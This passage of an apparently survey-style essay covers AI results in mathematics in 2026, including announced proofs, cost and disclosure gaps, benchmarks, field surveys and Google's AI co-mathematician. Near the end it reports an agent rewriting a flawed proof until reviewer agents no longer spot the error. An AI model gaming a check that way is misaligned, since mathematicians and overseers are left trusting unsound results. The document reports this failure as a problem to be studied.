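The second line picks out a zero, and the third excludes the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

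*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof that solved a problem computer scientists had treated since the 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in their field.

GeekRadar reports that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model produced six papers constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres. An exotic sphere can be matched point for point with the ordinary sphere without tearing, but no such match is smooth in both directions. These spheres are counterexamples to the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

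### Five gaps in the evidence

Epoch AI calls results like these an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. That proof holds no matter what else the AI company tried.

Other conclusions need more information. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao named four gaps in the evidence from announced results. Epoch AI added the last one here:

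- Companies announce successes and rarely report failures.
- They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost.
- Outsiders cannot tell how much mathematicians guided the model.
- Part of a solution may already be in the literature.
- Nobody has compared different models on the same problems.

OpenAI's August release shows the trouble with unreported failures, since outsiders can only guess at the success rate. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the company calling the ten results "a selection". theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account, passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would put the rate at 2%. A comment published by Understanding AI gives a guess of 1% to 5% at most, along with a recollection that Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned failures, including on the Millennium problems.

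The cost is just as unclear. OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 (quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), which could mean for all ten or for each. Willison (2026) read it as $2,000 each, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If OpenAI did try 500 problems, as rumoured, and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about $10,000 on the first reading and $100,000 on the second.

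OpenAI disclosed that its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

The September work also shows how hard it is to separate human guidance from the model's own work. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question and, after seeing the Euler result, judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people may not have supplied any mathematical ideas, but choosing what to work on and when to switch is a large part of research.

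The direction of the work may also have come from outside OpenAI. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just shown that the Euler equations can break down under a force. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and adopted the method they were using on the full problem. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said the model had solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof did use a method similar to theirs. OpenAI added that nobody had accessed the pair's data, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute doesn't affect the proof's correctness, but it weakens the case that AI found the approach alone.

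AI proofs overlap with the literature to varying degrees. A model that reproduces a published proof has discovered nothing, but one that combines known techniques in a new way is doing what mathematicians often do. The unit distance proof was more than a copy, since people soon applied its technique to something else.

Models are difficult to compare on an open problem after one of them has solved it. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, nobody knew whether other companies' models or an earlier OpenAI model could have found it. Researchers can still try the problem on models trained before May 2026, but the training data of newer models may include the solution.

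### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October included more information than its earlier ones. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, along with the number of problems it had tried, an estimate of the computing used and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

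The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They found complete Lean proofs for 42%. The success rate depends on what counts:

| Counted as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported progress | 372 | 9.3% |
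| Full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The share of papers with Lean proofs is a lower limit on the share that were correct, since OpenAI promised to add more proofs. By November, about 45% of the papers had Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. But as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. That check is easy for the result on zeros above 7/8, whose Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function.

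Results without a Lean proof are less certain. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of them "could have issues". The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the true share with errors was probably higher, because few people could have read many of the rest in four days.

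Errors matter more when papers rely on one another. One manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the full proof would have about an 86% chance of being sound.

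Human guidance seems to have been light. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check this for the others. The proof about zeros above 7/8 did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than most.

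OpenAI said each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. If the model used the same amount on each of the 4,000 problems, the whole run would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

The solutions drew on existing work, sometimes in surprising ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two otherwise unrelated problems. The technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert later extended. Sauer did not think the model had merely copied their work, and called the solutions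 "deeply creative".

The 9% is the success rate of one unreleased model on 4,000 problems that OpenAI chose. No other company had run its own model on those problems, so it is unknown whether another developer's model would have done better or worse.

### Counting solved problems against a list

We can start with a list of important open problems and count how many anyone has solved, instead of asking how many problems a company attempted. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used existing lists such as the Millennium problems and the mathematician Ben Green's collection of 100 open problems. It found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up by August, but called this hard to benchmark.

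In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That annual rate is 16 times the previous record of four in a single year.

The count also doesn't support the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both counterexamples, and The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more conjectures that people announced to be false in late July. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%, though some of those results are also in the top-300 count.

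A fixed list solves the problem of unreported failures, because every unsolved problem stays in the denominator. It has weaknesses of its own:

- Papers mention a problem because it is old, has a memorable name or is useful as an assumption, as well as because it is important. Large fields also produce more papers.
- The problems are not independent. The local smoothing proof settles three well-known conjectures at once, so 32 resolved problems may represent far fewer than 32 separate discoveries.
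- A problem solved in 1995 soon stops attracting papers, while one that stayed open until 2026 collected another 30 years of mentions. This may leave out problems that people solved earlier and make past progress look slower than it was.
- The count reveals nothing about costs or the human share of the work.

In ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important, considering fame and practical use as well as mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed proofs for 90 of those 500 in its October release. This ranking method avoids counting mentions in the literature, but the models' judgments may reflect the same literature. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, which removes the bias against problems solved long ago. For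 each problem, they estimate the probability that a public solution exists, label a solution "likely" only above 90%, and record the earliest public date they found.

### What happened to the benchmarks

By late 2026, the best evidence of what AI could do in mathematics came from outside the benchmarks. This was partly because companies had unreleased models that independent testers could not run, and partly because benchmarks had much smaller budgets. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per problem, while OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes would have cost more than $6 million at public prices. Running a benchmark once with that budget for each of 68 problems would cost over $400 million.

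Announced results also settle open problems that benchmarks rely on. For example, an October paper in Fortnow's list proves that five colours are not enough for the plane, refuting one of the three colouring conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős.

Controlled tests are still better for answering other questions. A mathematician deciding whether to spend $300 on a problem needs to know how often that works. The Erdős test measures this for five public models and compares them fairly.

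The October release came closer to a test than a bare announcement would, because it gave the number of attempts and an average cost. To make such an announcement a full test, a company would also have to publish its list of problems before the run, report the cost of the failures, and let other developers' models try the same problems.

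## The challenges that surveys of the field list, and how they stand

Ju and Dong, both at Peking University, published a survey of AI in mathematics in January 2026 and revised it in May. It lists seven challenges. By December 2026 the field had largely met four of them and partly met the other three.

### Narrow and general models

Ju and Dong divide the field into models designed for one kind of mathematical problem and general models, mainly language models, that accept any question. Narrow models need less data and computing power, but they rarely work on a new problem without major changes.

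One of their examples of a narrow model concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − x. If we work only with remainders after division by 5, this equation has seven solutions. A curve's trace at a prime is the prime minus the number of solutions found this way, so the trace here is 5 − 7 = −2. Researchers trained a simple classifier on the traces of many curves to predict each curve's rank, which measures how many independent rational solutions it has. The classifier worked so well that they looked for the reason. When they averaged the traces of curves with the same rank, the averages rose and fell in waves, a pattern they named murmurations. The classifier led people to the pattern, but they had to recognise it and work out the theory themselves.

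### Exams at Peking University

To test general models, Ju and Dong took 100 problems from final exams in 11 undergraduate subjects at their university. Experts marked each answer from 0 to 5, and Ju and Dong converted the marks to a scale of 100. GPT-4 scored below 60. The other four models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did much better, and several scored above 90.

They then gave o3-mini 58 problems from the university's qualifying exams for doctoral students, where it averaged 84.4. It did best in algebra and worst in geometry and topology. Ju and Dong took this as a sign that models handle abstract algebra better than geometric intuition, assuming that the exams are equally hard for students. But the 58 problems covered four fields, about 15 each, so a few bad answers could change the order.

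The score of 84.4 on the qualifying exams may overstate how close o3-mini is to research level, because it got only about 2% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where experts also marked written solutions. Qualifying exams mostly test standard material that students have prepared, while olympiad problems require an idea the contestant hasn't seen. Ju and Dong also warned that the models' training data might have included the exam problems.

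They concluded that AI systems still lacked the depth of reasoning that research requires. Their evidence included Gemini 3 Pro's 19% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and DeepSeek-R1's 33% on the hardest FATE algebra problems.

### Expert knowledge in setting up problems

Ju and Dong's first challenge is that narrow models depend on experts. In the elliptic curve study, someone had to choose to describe the curves by their traces. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a scoring function picks the better versions, also depends on experts. It improved the record for how many equal balls can touch a central ball in 11 dimensions. For a problem like this, an expert has to decide how to score an arrangement in which two balls overlap slightly.

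The field has largely met this challenge, because general models need much less preparation. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, note that the vast majority of the results in OpenAI's October release came from the same procedure. The release covered subjects as different as convex geometry and computational complexity, though people still chose the problems.

### The verification bottleneck

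Few people can check an advanced proof, and even they make mistakes. Ju and Dong give the example of the Busemann–Petty problem, which asks whether one symmetric convex shape must have a smaller volume than another if every slice through its centre is smaller than the matching slice of the other. In 1994 the *Annals of Mathematics* published a paper claiming that the answer is no in four or more dimensions, but a 1999 paper proved that it is yes in four.

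Lean would probably have caught the error, but Ju and Dong thought that models had too few formal proofs to learn from. Yang, Poesia and colleagues (2024) had the same worry in *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*. They cited a collection of proofs in six formal languages that totaled only 500 megabytes, far less than the Python code available on GitHub.

The shortage mattered less than either survey expected, and the field has largely met this challenge. In the month Ju and Dong's survey appeared, *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) announced an agent that proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean. The agent used general models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2) without extra training on Lean.

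Lean's library, Mathlib, was also growing quickly, from about 161,000 theorems when Yang and colleagues wrote to more than 250,000 a year later. In 2026 Lean's chief architect, de Moura, estimated that Mathlib needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. An earlier team took about 18 months to check one theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, whereas by November 2026 Anthropic's agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The remaining gap is coverage, since more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts still had no Lean code that month.

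### Formal statements with the right meaning

A Lean proof is useful only if its statement means what the mathematician intended. Ju and Dong wanted programs to filter out bad translations and experts to make the final decision.

The field has partly met this challenge. Jiang, Liang and colleagues describe a June 2026 audit of five Lean benchmarks and their variants, in which programs flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved that 398 were real. Some of the faulty statements were false, and others were vacuous, like a theorem about all natural numbers below zero, which is true because there are none.

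A program can certify faults like these because they depend only on the Lean statement, but it can't certify that a true and meaningful statement fails to match the original problem. The Putnam translation that allowed z = 0 was neither false nor vacuous, but it was much easier than the original. A language model can compare a statement with its prose source, as the public registry Palomar does for finished Lean projects, but this doesn't prove whether the two match.

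### Understanding as well as correctness

A good proof also explains why a result is true and gives people methods they can use elsewhere. Ju and Dong quote the geometer William Thurston, who said that mathematics is about understanding. They want AI to help find proofs that reveal new connections.

The field has partly met this challenge. AI proofs have produced reusable methods, such as the unit distance technique that people soon used to disprove another conjecture, but the written accounts are weaker. In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) compared AI accounts of results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding scored different features of a text using classifiers trained on separate sets of papers. For example, the score for follow-up questions came from a classifier trained to distinguish papers about open problems from ordinary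 ones.

| Feature of the text | AI score minus human score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Claims to settle the problem | +1.01 |
| Links between fields | +0.86 |
| Generality | −0.12 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 |
| Follow-up questions | −1.09 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 |

The difference in generality could easily be due to chance. Some of the other differences may come from the choice of texts, since an account of a solved problem has less reason to list open questions than a human paper that made partial progress on the problem. But this doesn't account for the difference in explanation of methods, because explaining methods matters at least as much when a problem has been solved.

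In First Proof's October round, referees judged ProofCouncil's proofs correct on nine problems but gave them full marks for exposition on only four, according to Jiang, Liang and colleagues.

### Working like an expert

Ju and Dong wanted agents to follow the routines of working mathematicians, such as reading papers and changing the plan when something fails. Another is computational sketching, their term for writing quick code to test an idea. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so someone might guess that it always is. A short program would find the exception at n = 40, where the value is 41².

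The field has partly met this challenge. Current agents search the literature, run code and revise failed proofs, but elaborate routines can also make the results worse. In the October round, a loop in ProofCouncil's harness replaced a better argument with a worse one, and the harness MerLean submitted a proof that relied on an obsolete definition.

Ju and Dong also hoped that agents would do useful jobs that people neglect, such as reorganising proofs or showing that a theorem holds under weaker conditions. The main tests don't measure either of these abilities.

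### Mathematicians' participation

Ju and Dong asked mathematicians to supply formal proofs, look for gaps in AI reasoning and identify what the systems do well and badly. Mathematicians have largely done this, for example by refereeing for First Proof.

Assessments of models' strengths and weaknesses by mathematical field go out of date quickly, though. Geometry and topology was o3-mini's weakest area in the Peking University exams, but in December 2026 an OpenAI model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres, one of the year's major results in topology.

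Taking part also doesn't give mathematicians control. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) warned that commercial interest could change what the field considers important. They supported benchmarks owned by the mathematical community and open-source tools that don't depend on any one company.

### AI as a copilot

Ju and Dong's last challenge was for mathematicians to accept AI as a copilot that suggests ideas, even if most of the ideas are wrong. They argued that this saves time when checking an idea is much quicker than finding one.

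If a suggestion is right with probability p and takes c hours to check, a researcher spends an average of c/p hours checking for each good idea. When 2% of suggestions are right and each takes ten minutes to check, that is about eight hours, which is worthwhile for an idea that would otherwise take weeks. If each check takes a full day, the average rises to 50 days, and most people would do better without the AI.

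Mathematicians have largely adopted AI, and by August 2026 a quarter of mathematics preprints acknowledged using it. However, the survey's description of AI as a copilot is already out of date. Ju and Dong expected people to do the final checking, but Lean now does much of it. Some systems also do far more than make suggestions, since most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

### What other surveys list

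Three other accounts cover much of the same ground. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs in December 2024. Chen and Jiang finished their lecture notes in April 2026. Jiang, Liang and colleagues cover work up to 20 October 2026. Their group is based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, and its senior members include Terence Tao.

| Challenge | Dec 2024 | Jan 2026 (Ju and Dong) | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
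|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason well enough | Yes | Yes | – | – | Largely met |
| Enough formal training data | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Largely met |
| Formal statements with the right meaning | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Partly met |
| New conjectures and concepts | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Unmet |
| Credit and authorship | – | – | Yes | Yes | Unmet |
| More proofs than people can read | – | – | – | Yes | Unmet |

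Surveys no longer list whether models can reason well enough as a challenge. Yang and colleagues called it an open question whether Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can reason logically at all, and asked how best to search for proofs. Jiang, Liang and colleagues wrote that generating proofs was no longer the only central bottleneck, and that turning solutions into lasting mathematical knowledge was harder.

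All four accounts include, in some form, the challenge of coming up with new conjectures and concepts. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a program can easily produce endless new statements, but that nobody knows how to compute which ones are interesting. Chen and Jiang ranked creating whole theories as the highest form of mathematical creativity. The main AI results of 2026 all settled questions that people had already asked, so they provide little evidence of progress on this challenge.

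Surveys also keep listing collaboration with mathematicians as a challenge, but the problem has changed. In 2024 the problem was that proof assistants were hard to use. By October 2026, companies were releasing proofs without the prompts, failed attempts or models used to produce them, so outsiders could check the result but not how much of it was the AI's own work. Jiang, Liang and colleagues propose a checklist for such releases that includes the number of problems tried, the computing used and every important human contribution.

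The newest challenges come from AI's success in mathematics. Chen and Jiang ask who deserves credit when AI supplies the main idea, and what mathematics courses should teach when machines can solve the standard problems. Epoch AI changed its own rules on credit twice in two months, which suggests that the question of credit is far from settled. Commelin and colleagues warned in March that AI-written papers were further straining an already overloaded publication system.

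In June, First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, one expert would need roughly 1,100 days, or more than four working years, to read the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Lean can confirm that the proofs are correct, but it can't identify which ones are worth reading.

### Why the surveys dated so quickly

Yang and colleagues divided theorem proving into levels, from checking formal proofs (level 0) to solving open problems beyond human ability (level 5). They thought level 5 "categorically out of reach" for the systems of December 2024. They also expected AI to make its discoveries in formal languages, because checking prose proofs would take too much work. Seventeen months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in prose. But Yang and colleagues were right that prose proofs are laborious to check,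 and companies now usually translate their major proofs into Lean soon after finding them.

Ju and Dong's claim about research held for about a month. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved six of the ten problems in First Proof's first batch, as Anthropic (2026) reported in its monthly roundup. In March, Avigad (2026) wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that AI could prove research-level theorems, both formally and informally. In their 5 May revision, Ju and Dong acknowledged that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had produced publishable results with checks in ordinary prose. On 20 May, OpenAI announced the unit distance result.

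The survey dated quickly partly because its exam study used old models. The newest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was about ten months old when the survey appeared.

One of its main figures also came from a faulty test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on FrontierMath Tier 4, solving nine of 48 problems. Epoch AI's later audit suggests that only about 29 of the 48 were sound, which would put the model's score on the sound problems at roughly 31%, still low but much less discouraging.

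Ju and Dong also expected progress to require formal feedback, expert knowledge and specially designed workflows. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so formal feedback may well have helped. But GPT-6 Astra produced seven correct proofs in First Proof, each from a single prompt, which suggests that general improvements to the models mattered more than special workflows.

Experts in the field also had to change their minds. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026, he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks.

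Claims about the purpose of mathematics have held up better than claims about what AI can't do. Chen and Jiang wrote in April that AI could not yet match the "flash of inspiration" of human mathematicians, a claim that is hard to test. They gave Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry on new concepts as an example of the highest creativity. That is a clearer standard, and no AI result of 2026 has met it.

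Even careful surveys have quickly gone out of date. Jiang, Liang and colleagues gave exact dates for the evidence they used and avoided general forecasts. They noted that OpenAI's October result on the zeros of the zeta function did not prove the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis 31 days after their cut-off.

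## Testing AI as a research partner

A mathematician's work includes finding a question, searching the literature, computing examples, guessing a pattern, proving lemmas, checking drafts and writing up the result. Most benchmarks cover only the proving. In *The Mathematician's Assistant*, Henkel (2025) recommended treating AI as a copilot, as Ju and Dong did, and listed seven uses for it in mathematical research, including brainstorming, reading the literature, linking different fields and writing. Only one of the seven, mathematical reasoning, has a long series of tests.

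### Guessing a pattern

Machine learning can find a relationship that nobody has noticed, and mathematicians can then turn it into a theorem. Alex Davies and colleagues did this in knot theory in 2021. Their method is easiest to follow on a known relationship. Suppose we want to find out what determines the number of faces of a solid such as a cube or a pyramid.

1. We collect many solids and record the number of corners, the number of edges, the volume and the surface area of each.
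2. We train a neural network to predict the number of faces from these four measurements, and test it on solids it has not seen. If it does much better than chance, there is some relationship to find.
3. We check how much the predictions depend on each measurement. The volume and surface area turn out not to matter.
4. A person looks for a formula in the other two and may arrive at Euler's: faces = edges − corners + 2. A cube has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces.
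5. Someone proves the formula.

Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, from geometric measurements of the space around the knot. The mathematicians on the team combined the three measurements that mattered most to the prediction into one number, the slope, and conjectured that it stays close to twice the signature. The conjecture was false for some knots, so they changed it and proved the new version. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls the network an "intuition pump" because it found the correlation but wrote none of the proof.

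A network's accuracy on unseen knots is evidence that a pattern exists, but not that the pattern is new or interesting. A network would be just as accurate if it rediscovered a textbook formula. People also chose which measurements to use, as in the elliptic curve study that led to murmurations.

### Computing examples

Some questions ask for the best example of something, and a program can often score the examples. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024, uses such scores to improve programs that build examples.

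One of its problems concerns cap sets. Take all the points whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many to try every subset. FunSearch works like this:

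1. People write a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line.
2. A language model reads some of the best priority rules so far and writes a new one.
3. The program builds a set with the new rule, and a checker counts its points.
4. Rules that produce large sets go back into the pool, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch produced a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The method works even if the language model writes bad rules most of the time, because the checker discards them.

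AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to whole programs. According to Henkel, Google DeepMind gave it more than 50 problems, and it beat the best known result on 20% of them, though the developers had chosen the problems.

The improvements vary in importance. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that 2 × 2 matrices need seven instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a way that takes 48. In another problem, mathematicians knew that a certain constant lay between 0.88922 and 1. AlphaEvolve raised the lower limit to 0.8962, which narrows the range by about 6%.

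Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, report that AlphaEvolve's users spend considerable effort deciding exactly which problem to work on, often using small trial runs. The 20% success rate does not reflect that work.

Searches like these may also change which questions are worth asking. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the main results of 2026, Daniel Litt said that looking for a construction can take him a few days even when it needs little cleverness, so he may not pursue an idle question. He expected the main benefit of AI to be that trying the first obvious idea would take almost no effort. But he thought that models asked to look for interesting examples in algebraic geometry would almost always fail. In July, Claude Fable 5 found the map that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. This is an example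 of roughly that kind, although a mathematician had suggested the problem.

### Searching, checking and writing

Mathematicians often praise AI for finding papers. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, calls ChatGPT "fantastic" at finding references and connections that Google Scholar can't, because Google Scholar doesn't search by meaning. Another mathematician, Javier Gómez-Serrano, estimates that he spends about two thirds of his time using AI.

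Litt doubted that better literature search would raise mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two, because finding papers is not what holds most research back. The two estimates don't conflict, since a person can use a tool all day and still get only slightly more done.

Zheng and colleagues knew of a benchmark for general fact-finding but none for literature search in research mathematics. OEIS Open, the set of conjectures about number sequences, provides some indirect evidence. Epoch AI reports that giving agents an offline library of mathematics papers did not change how many of the conjectures they settled. Many of those conjectures are obscure, so the library may have contained little about them.

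Tests of proof checking mainly use contest problems. The Open Proof Corpus, released in June 2025, contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs that people marked as right or wrong. Henkel reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% of proofs correctly, compared with 90.4% for human judges. Three of the four models compared had the most trouble judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of the other models' proofs. Mathematicians should therefore usually have a draft checked by a different model from the one that helped write it.

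For writing up, the closest thing to a test is the separate mark for exposition that referees gave in First Proof's October round.

| Task | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a question | No established test | – |
| Searching the literature | OEIS Open, with and without a library | No difference |
| Computing examples | AlphaEvolve's 50 or so problems | New records on 20% |
| Guessing a pattern | Accuracy on unseen data, in single studies | Much better than chance for knots |
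| Proving a lemma | First Proof, October 2026 | Best system solved 9 of 10 |
| Checking a draft | Open Proof Corpus (contest proofs) | 85.4%, against 90.4% for people |
| Writing up | First Proof's marks for exposition | Full marks on 4 of the best system's 9 correct proofs |

### Google's AI co-mathematician

Zheng and colleagues built the AI co-mathematician to help with all of these tasks in one place. It is a harness for Google's Gemini models:

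1. The mathematician describes a problem. A coordinating agent asks what exactly they want to know and proposes a research question and a list of goals. Work starts when the mathematician approves them.
2. The coordinator opens parallel workstreams for the goals. One might search the literature while another writes code and a third attempts a proof.
3. Each workstream produces a written report. Reviewer agents look for errors in its logic, code and references, and the report is finished only when all of them approve it.
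4. If a workstream cannot satisfy its reviewers, the system marks it as unfinished and tells the mathematician, who can send new instructions at any time.
5. Failed attempts stay on file, and notes in the margins of each report record where its claims came from.

Zheng and colleagues argue that models already solve set problems at or above the level of human experts, so further gains there matter less. They want to test other skills, such as finding mistakes in research papers, and to measure systems by how much they help a person. Their evidence on how much systems help people consists of three case studies.

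In the most detailed one, the Oxford mathematician Marc Lackenby worked on an open question about finite groups. A group can be described by generators and relations, and a description of a finite group is "just finite" if deleting any one relation makes the group infinite. For example, the generator a with the relation a² = 1 gives a group of two elements. This description is just finite, because without the relation all the powers of a are different and the group is infinite. If we add the relation a⁴ = 1, the group stays the same, but the description is no longer just finite, because we can delete a⁴ = 1 and the group is still finite. The question was whether every finite group has a just finite description.

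The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. The first result was a proof that a reviewer agent had marked as flawed. Lackenby read it anyway, saw a clever strategy in it, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof that the answer is yes, and Lackenby generalised it and added examples. The system's first attempt would have scored zero on a test of finished proofs, even though it contained the idea Lackenby needed.

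Gergely Bérczi gave the system several conjectures about a sequence of coefficients, along with notes on what he had already tried. It produced proofs of two of them, and people were still checking these proofs when the paper came out. It also found that one conjecture, as he had stated it, was false in the two smallest cases. Semon Rezchikov got a proof of a key lemma for his work on Hamiltonian systems, which other AI systems had failed to prove from the same prompt. He said the system also helped him abandon an approach that he might otherwise have spent a week on.

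These cases are evidence that the system can help, but they don't show how often it does. Zheng and colleagues chose them from a small group of early users and say that other users found the system less effective. Not all the users were independent testers. Lackenby advised the co-mathematician's developers on its workflow and interface, and he had worked with one of them, Davies, on the 2021 knot theorem. Rezchikov's comparison with other systems was informal, and the paper notes that nobody repeated the attempts under controlled conditions.

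The system's scores on a fixed set of problems are easier to interpret. Google tested it on 100 unpublished research-level problems, where it did much better than a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini Deep Think. On one problem about tilings, it converted the question into a logic puzzle that standard software can solve, while the other two tried to solve it purely by theory, which was much harder.

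Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath Tier 4 test itself, so that Google did not see the problems. The co-mathematician solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which many of its agents use. Part of the gap may come from computing power, because the co-mathematician had up to 48 hours and no token limit, while Epoch AI's usual harness stops at a fixed number of tokens.

After Epoch AI corrected the problems in June, the co-mathematician's score rose to 75.6% (31 of 41 problems), according to abvx's newsletter article *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*. GPT-5.5 scored about 73%, roughly one problem fewer.

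Neither score measures how well the system works with a mathematician, because Google switched off the opening conversation for these tests, replaced the list of goals with a single instruction to solve the problem, and prevented the system from asking for help. Lackenby could not have made his contribution under these conditions.

### Where the reviewing fails

In one of the two review failures that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent that can't repair a flawed argument keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the error each time it reads a new version. After ten versions, the chance that it has missed the error at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The team says this failure is relatively rare, so the real reviewers are probably stricter or the loops shorter. But the errors the reviewers miss are also hard for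 people to find.

The opposite failure is that the agents never agree. They revise and reject endlessly, and their arguments become less connected to reality. Early users learned to recognise this "death spiral" and to trust the results less.

The team also found that mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful reasoning, which is unreliable when a language model does the typesetting. The margin notes are partly meant to counter this association. The team considers the models far worse than people at judging what to do next when something unexpected happens in a long run.

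### Questions that have no answer

A good partner also has to notice when a question assumes something false. For example, someone might ask for the smallest whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. No such number exists, because squares always leave a remainder of 0 or 1. A model that points this out has done better than one that answers "5".

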